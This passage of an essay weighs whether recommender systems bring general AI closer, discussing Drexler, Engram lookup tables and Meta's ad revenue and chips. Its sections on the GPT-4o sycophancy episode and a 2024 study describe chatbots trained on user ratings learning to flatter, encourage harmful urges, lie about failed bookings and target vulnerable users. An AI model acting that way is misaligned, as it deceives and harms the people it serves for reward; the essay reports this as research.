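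Most of Composer's ability came from elsewhere. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open general-purpose model, further on code and then with large-scale reinforcement learning. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

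### When people reward flattery

Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That condition failed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

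Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in a live test liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

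This was a single update, not continuous learning, and the ratings were only one of several possible causes. But it closely resembles YouTube's experience with clicks. An easily collected measure differed from what people wanted, and the live test couldn't reveal the problem because it relied on much the same measure. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

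Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that the consequences could be worse. They took a small chatbot that had been through safety training and almost always behaved well, then repeatedly trained it on ratings from simulated users in four situations.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
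|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | To encourage the urge |
| A booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about a risky choice | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

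The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible answers.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations. With the filter, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from travelling instead. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change.

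The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of the four situations is unrealistic. The results show what training can produce if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do. In the simulations of recommenders that change people's preferences, the recommenders gained most by giving up clicks now for more clicks later. The chatbot needed no such long-term plan, because it trained on conversations of only one or two turns, and flattery and lies earned a good rating straight away.

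### What a more general learner does with the same signal

A video feed can only reorder existing videos, while a language model can write almost anything. A thumbs-up can therefore reward far more kinds of behaviour in a language model, including some the developer never considered. A language model also starts with a lot of knowledge about people. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation had to infer a user's politics from a series of clicks, but a chatbot can often infer them from the wording of one question.

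It is less clear that feedback from users makes a general model more capable. Cursor's gains were in programming, which its models already did, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reported improvement mostly in following instructions. Baseten argues that the cost of continual learning rises with generality, so models that keep learning will have to specialise. Baseten may have a commercial interest in a market with many specialised models, but Jackson and colleagues at Cursor were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work.

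A general model can still apply what it learns from feedback on one task to other tasks. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one situation often appeared in others. Nobody has shown anything similar for a recommender trained only on clicks, which has no other situations where it could apply what it learns.

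## Have they brought more general AI closer?

Recommenders, ad systems and spam filters could bring general AI closer in three ways. They might become general AI as engineers improve them, supply methods that work in broader systems, or provide the money, computing hardware and data that other systems need. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### The first-step fallacy

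In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that people often make the mistake of assuming that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any progress in narrow AI brings general AI closer. Her examples include people hailing the chess computer Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution, and IBM later saying much the same about Watson, its question-answering system.

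The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the mistake of assuming that early success at a limited task is a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer, but only as far as the top of the tree, and it doesn't help the monkey build a rocket. Similarly, a click model can keep getting better at predicting clicks on item IDs without ever learning what the items are.

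Mitchell supports the argument with the history of expert systems, programs from the 1980s that followed rules written by specialists. These programs often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense without realizing it, so they never wrote it down. Dreyfus thought common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum from narrow to general AI. The machine learning of the 1990s, the tradition that produced spam filters and early recommenders, mostly aimed at specific tasks rather than general intelligence.

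However, a fallacious inference can still have a true conclusion. Mitchell's third example of a supposed first step was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and it now looks much more like a real first step than the other two. The most general systems of 2026 are language models of the same broad type, trained further by reinforcement learning. Mitchell also noted that people were citing transformers trained by prediction, and deep reinforcement learning, as progress towards human-like AI, and both are now main components of those systems.

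Training on a task that looks narrow can therefore make a model better at many other tasks, as training to predict the next word did. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, described a similar effect in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Patel. Meta had not made programming a priority for its Llama 2 model because it didn't expect people to ask for much code on WhatsApp. It then found that training on code also helped models reason about other subjects, so it used a lot of code to train Llama 3.

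Recommenders have also become much better at recommending since Amazon offered Pazzani a lid too small for his pan, but not at other tasks. The ability of Meta's GenRecs to recognise that two new jerseys were alike came from a language model. Cristianini may be right that recommenders are good examples of AI agents, but none is known to have become a general-purpose system.

### Assembling general ability from narrow parts

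A collection of narrow systems might be general even if none of its members is. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could be a growing set of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design, each with its own task. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a single machine with something like a mind. He compares the services to tiles on a floor that represents every possible task, where a broad service is a large tile and a gap is a task that no service can do yet.

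On this account, general intelligence requires one of the services to develop new services where there are gaps. If somebody wanted to identify mushrooms and no service could do it, the development service might collect photographs, train a model and add it to the set. The first request would take a long time, but later ones would be quick. Drexler expects this to become possible because developing AI consists of tasks that people do, and if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate those too.

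The set also needs a way to send each request to the right service, and Drexler's proposal for this looks a lot like a recommender. Every task and every service would have an embedding, and the system would pick the service closest to the task. For example, a request to read a French menu might have the embedding (0.8, 0.2), a translation service (0.9, 0.1) and a chess program (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying and adding as before gives 0.74 for translation and 0.26 for chess. To show that such matching could work on a large scale, Drexler cites a method that Alibaba was already using to recommend products, which finds 100 close matches among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds. A recommender might then contribute to general intelligence by choosing which service handles each request, even if recommending videos is only a small part of what the whole set must do.

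Drexler also had a good reason to expect many specialised parts. In 2019, different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated languages, and it would have been surprising if one design had turned out to be best for all of them. But a single language model can now do many tasks, including translating, writing programs and proving theorems, and nobody built it by joining existing translation and chess programs.

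Some of the joining has also moved inside the model. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's engineers had written special code to connect Llama 2 to tools such as search engines, but Llama 3 could run a search without it. He called such hand-written connections brittle and not general, and said Meta tried to build more of their function into each new model.

Drexler's picture still partly fits what happened. The search engine remains a separate service. Many large language models also contain a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each token. Drexler gave this as an example of matching tasks to services inside a network, but the experts normally learn together as parts of one model and don't start out as separate products.

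The Gemini agents that redesign YouTube's recommender come close to being a service that develops services. The broad ability belongs to Gemini, and the recommender is what it works on. Without the recommender, YouTube would lose its recommendations, but Gemini could still do everything else. So even if Drexler is right that general AI will be organised as a set of services, a better recommender improves one service without covering any of the tasks that the others can't yet do.

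### Bandits and embedding tables

A narrow system might contribute a method to more general AI without becoming broader itself, and bandit methods look like a good candidate. A developer who trains a language model on users' ratings of single answers faces much the same problem as a news site choosing a headline. The user's request is the situation, the answer is the action, and nobody finds out how the user would have rated a different answer. Cursor's Tab model learned when to offer a suggestion from the same kind of feedback.

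But this likeness doesn't show that language model developers got the idea from recommenders. Statisticians were studying bandit problems decades before the web existed, partly to decide which treatment the next patient in a medical trial should get. Websites gave researchers huge amounts of data for testing and refining the methods, as Yahoo did in 2009. Recommendation and language modelling could both have drawn on the older work.

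Large embedding tables are a more interesting case, because they hold most of the parameters in many recommenders and, since 2026, some language models have had them too. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary transformer has no built-in way to look something up, so it may need several layers of calculation to recognise a familiar name that spans several tokens. The paper's module, Engram, applies a fixed formula called a hash function to the last few tokens to get row numbers in very large tables. It then adds the embeddings in those rows to the model's calculation.

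Different phrases can end up sharing a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so the model also has to decide how far to trust what it fetches. It does this with a gate, α, which is a number between 0 and 1:

contribution = α × retrieved embedding

If the embedding fits the context, α is high, but if the two conflict, α falls towards 0 and the embedding has little effect on the model.

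Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of calculation per token. The best ones had 20% to 25% of their spare parameters (those not in use for every token) in the tables. With 27 billion parameters, the version with Engram scored 3.4 points higher than the version without it on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The larger gain in reasoning is surprising because Engram is basically a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues explain that the lookups save the early layers from reconstructing familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network free for harder work.

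This shows that a component much like the largest part of a recommender can improve a general model. However, Engram comes mainly from language research. The paper traces it to n-gram models, an old technique for predicting a word from the few before it, and to earlier work on hashed word embeddings.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that did come from recommenders. When engineers shrink a recommender's tables by storing the numbers less precisely, the standard rule is to keep the most precision for the rows that the system reads most often. The paper reports that Engram's tables take up 203 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or 40% of the stored model, and engineers would like to shrink them in this way too. But the tables contain much of the model's information about obscure subjects. Setting them to zero cut its accuracy on questions about little-known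 people and works from about 52% to about 16%.

In the language model, this frequency rule did worse than a random choice. Chen and colleagues used it to pick 41% of lookups for extra precision, which eliminated just 26% of the error that could be avoided in this way. Picking the same number of lookups at random would eliminate 41%. Choosing by frequency would make sense if every lookup affected the output equally, but the gate makes some count far more than others. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the model constantly uses the rows for the "The" that opens the book's title, but the gate there is only 0.035, so small errors in those rows have little effect on the output. The rows for the rare word "Pianoplayers" have gates of 0.20 to 0.26. Chen and colleagues got better results by using the gate to choose which lookups to read more precisely.

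### From language to recommendation

Borrowing in the other direction, by recommenders from language models, is much easier to document. *How Can Recommender Systems Benefit from Large Language Models* (2023) describes conventional recommenders as tied to one domain by their item IDs, and says that the rise of language models is inspiring new designs. Some recommenders already used transformers by then. *Efficient Item ID Generation for Large-Scale LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) cites BERT4Rec, a recommender adapted from BERT, an early transformer language model, and Pinterest was using a transformer to process people's recent actions. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that researchers had begun to get recommendations from language models by prompting them, without much retraining.

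Meta's ad system developed in the same way. Meta's *2026* (2026), a post about its plans for the year, says that in late 2025 the company adopted a design that learns from things in a particular order, "like words in a sentence". It also doubled the number of processors used to train GEM, its large ad model. Together with extra data from Instagram, these changes raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%.

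*LLM2Rec* (2025) passes the knowledge across more directly. It trains a language model further on records of what people chose, then gives the model's embeddings of the items to an ordinary recommender, after a simple adjustment:

z′ = wz + b

Here z is the language model's embedding of an item and z′ is the version the recommender uses. The recommender learns w and b from its own data, so it can adapt the embeddings to shoes or films without learning from scratch what each item is.

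The evidence therefore suggests that recommendation research has borrowed from language research rather than the reverse, at least since transformers appeared. The evidence for borrowing in the other direction is limited to methods with a shared ancestry and one rule that failed when researchers tried it. Continual learning after release would be the most valuable thing to borrow from recommenders, but their method doesn't solve the problem of forgetting in a general model.

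### Advertising revenue and AI spending

The financial contribution is much larger. Meta earned just over $196 billion from advertising in 2025, out of total revenue of $201 billion, according to AdExchanger. It expects capital expenditure of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, on assets such as data centres and chips, which is about 70% of its 2025 advertising revenue.

The company's reports for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 show that this spending has grown quickly. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus its capital expenditure.

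| Billions of dollars | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.24 | 64.60 |
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 32.79 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.37 | 34.91 |
| Free cash flow | 10.62 | −2.12 |

Revenue rose by 26% in a year and capital expenditure by 80% (earlier quarter's figures from Meta, 2025), so Meta now spends slightly more than its business brings in. It had $82 billion in cash and securities to cover the difference, and it is creating a new class of shares partly to finance further investment. As Digiday put it in March, the profits from Meta's existing ranking system pay for the research, staff and data centres that might one day replace it.

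Not all of this spending is for general AI. Meta says its AI investments already increase advertising revenue by improving recommendations, but that its investments in its superintelligence lab will take longer to pay off. The lab's results so far include Muse Wonder, which the company calls its first frontier model.

Advertising money also helped at an earlier stage. Researchers at Google invented the transformer in 2017, when the company earned most of its income from ads, although they tested it on translation. But work on general AI had other sources of money too. OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT with money from investors, before it had any advertising business. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also relied on investors and paying customers, though Google was one of the investors.

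### Chips bought for short videos

Zuckerberg told Patel in an interview how buying hardware for recommendation helped Meta move into language models. Patel asked how Meta had known to buy so many H100s, the processors that AI developers most wanted, around 2022. Zuckerberg said Meta bought them because of Reels, Instagram's short videos. Meta had begun to recommend posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which increased the candidates for each user from thousands to hundreds of millions. It didn't have enough processors to train the necessary models, and it was falling behind TikTok.

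Zuckerberg decided never to be in that position again. He ordered enough processors for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order in case something else came up. He expected to use the extra processors to train large models of some sort, probably also related to content. When ChatGPT made language models a priority, Meta already had much of the hardware. This account is one executive's recollection and doesn't establish which chips trained which model, but Zuckerberg attributes the decision to a mistake rather than foresight.

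Recommendation systems also compete with language models for hardware. In April 2024, Meta had two clusters for training its big models, each with 22,000 to 24,000 processors. These would make up about 13% of the 350,000 processors it planned to have by the end of the year. Much of the rest was used for Reels and the feeds, and for running models for Meta's billions of users.

The company's own chips have a similar history. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes the MTIA 300, a chip that engineers first designed for ranking and recommendation. Training a large recommender means moving data between many chips very quickly, so they built fast networking into the chip. The same parts then became a foundation for chips that run generative AI, which produces text and images. Meta designed two later models, due in 2027, mainly to run generative AI, though they can also do recommendation.

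Data are a weaker link between these systems and more general AI. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that AI agents would be more valuable if they understood a person's history, interests and relationships, AdExchanger reported. Meta has plenty of this information, which could help an assistant choose a better birthday present for someone's sister but wouldn't enable it to do new kinds of tasks. The posts on Meta's apps could teach a language model much more, but people wrote them, and the recommender only ranked them.

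### Paying for a technology

Demand for more realistic video games funded much of the early development of graphics processors, which later turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. Without that demand, modern AI would probably have arrived later. But people don't generally take this as evidence that video games are a primitive form of general intelligence, or that studying them would show how to build a better language model.

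Advertising has made a similar contribution. If Meta had earned the same profits selling shoes, it would have bought the same processors, and the language models trained on them would have been no worse. What the ad system learned about its users mattered only because it raised revenue. A step towards general intelligence would have to contribute something that money from another source couldn't replace, such as a method or an ability that later systems build on. Dreyfus's argument is about steps of that kind, so even a large financial contribution doesn't count against it.

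Hardware and software are a little harder to separate from the work that produced them. A company in an unrelated industry would not have had data centres full of suitable processors, or engineers who knew how to train models on thousands of them at once. Meta also created PyTorch, which it describes as the most widely used software for machine learning. Large recommenders gave Meta reasons to build up this equipment and expertise, and both proved useful for language models. Meta's engineers could apply what they had learned about training large models, but nothing that a recommender had learned from clicks carried over.
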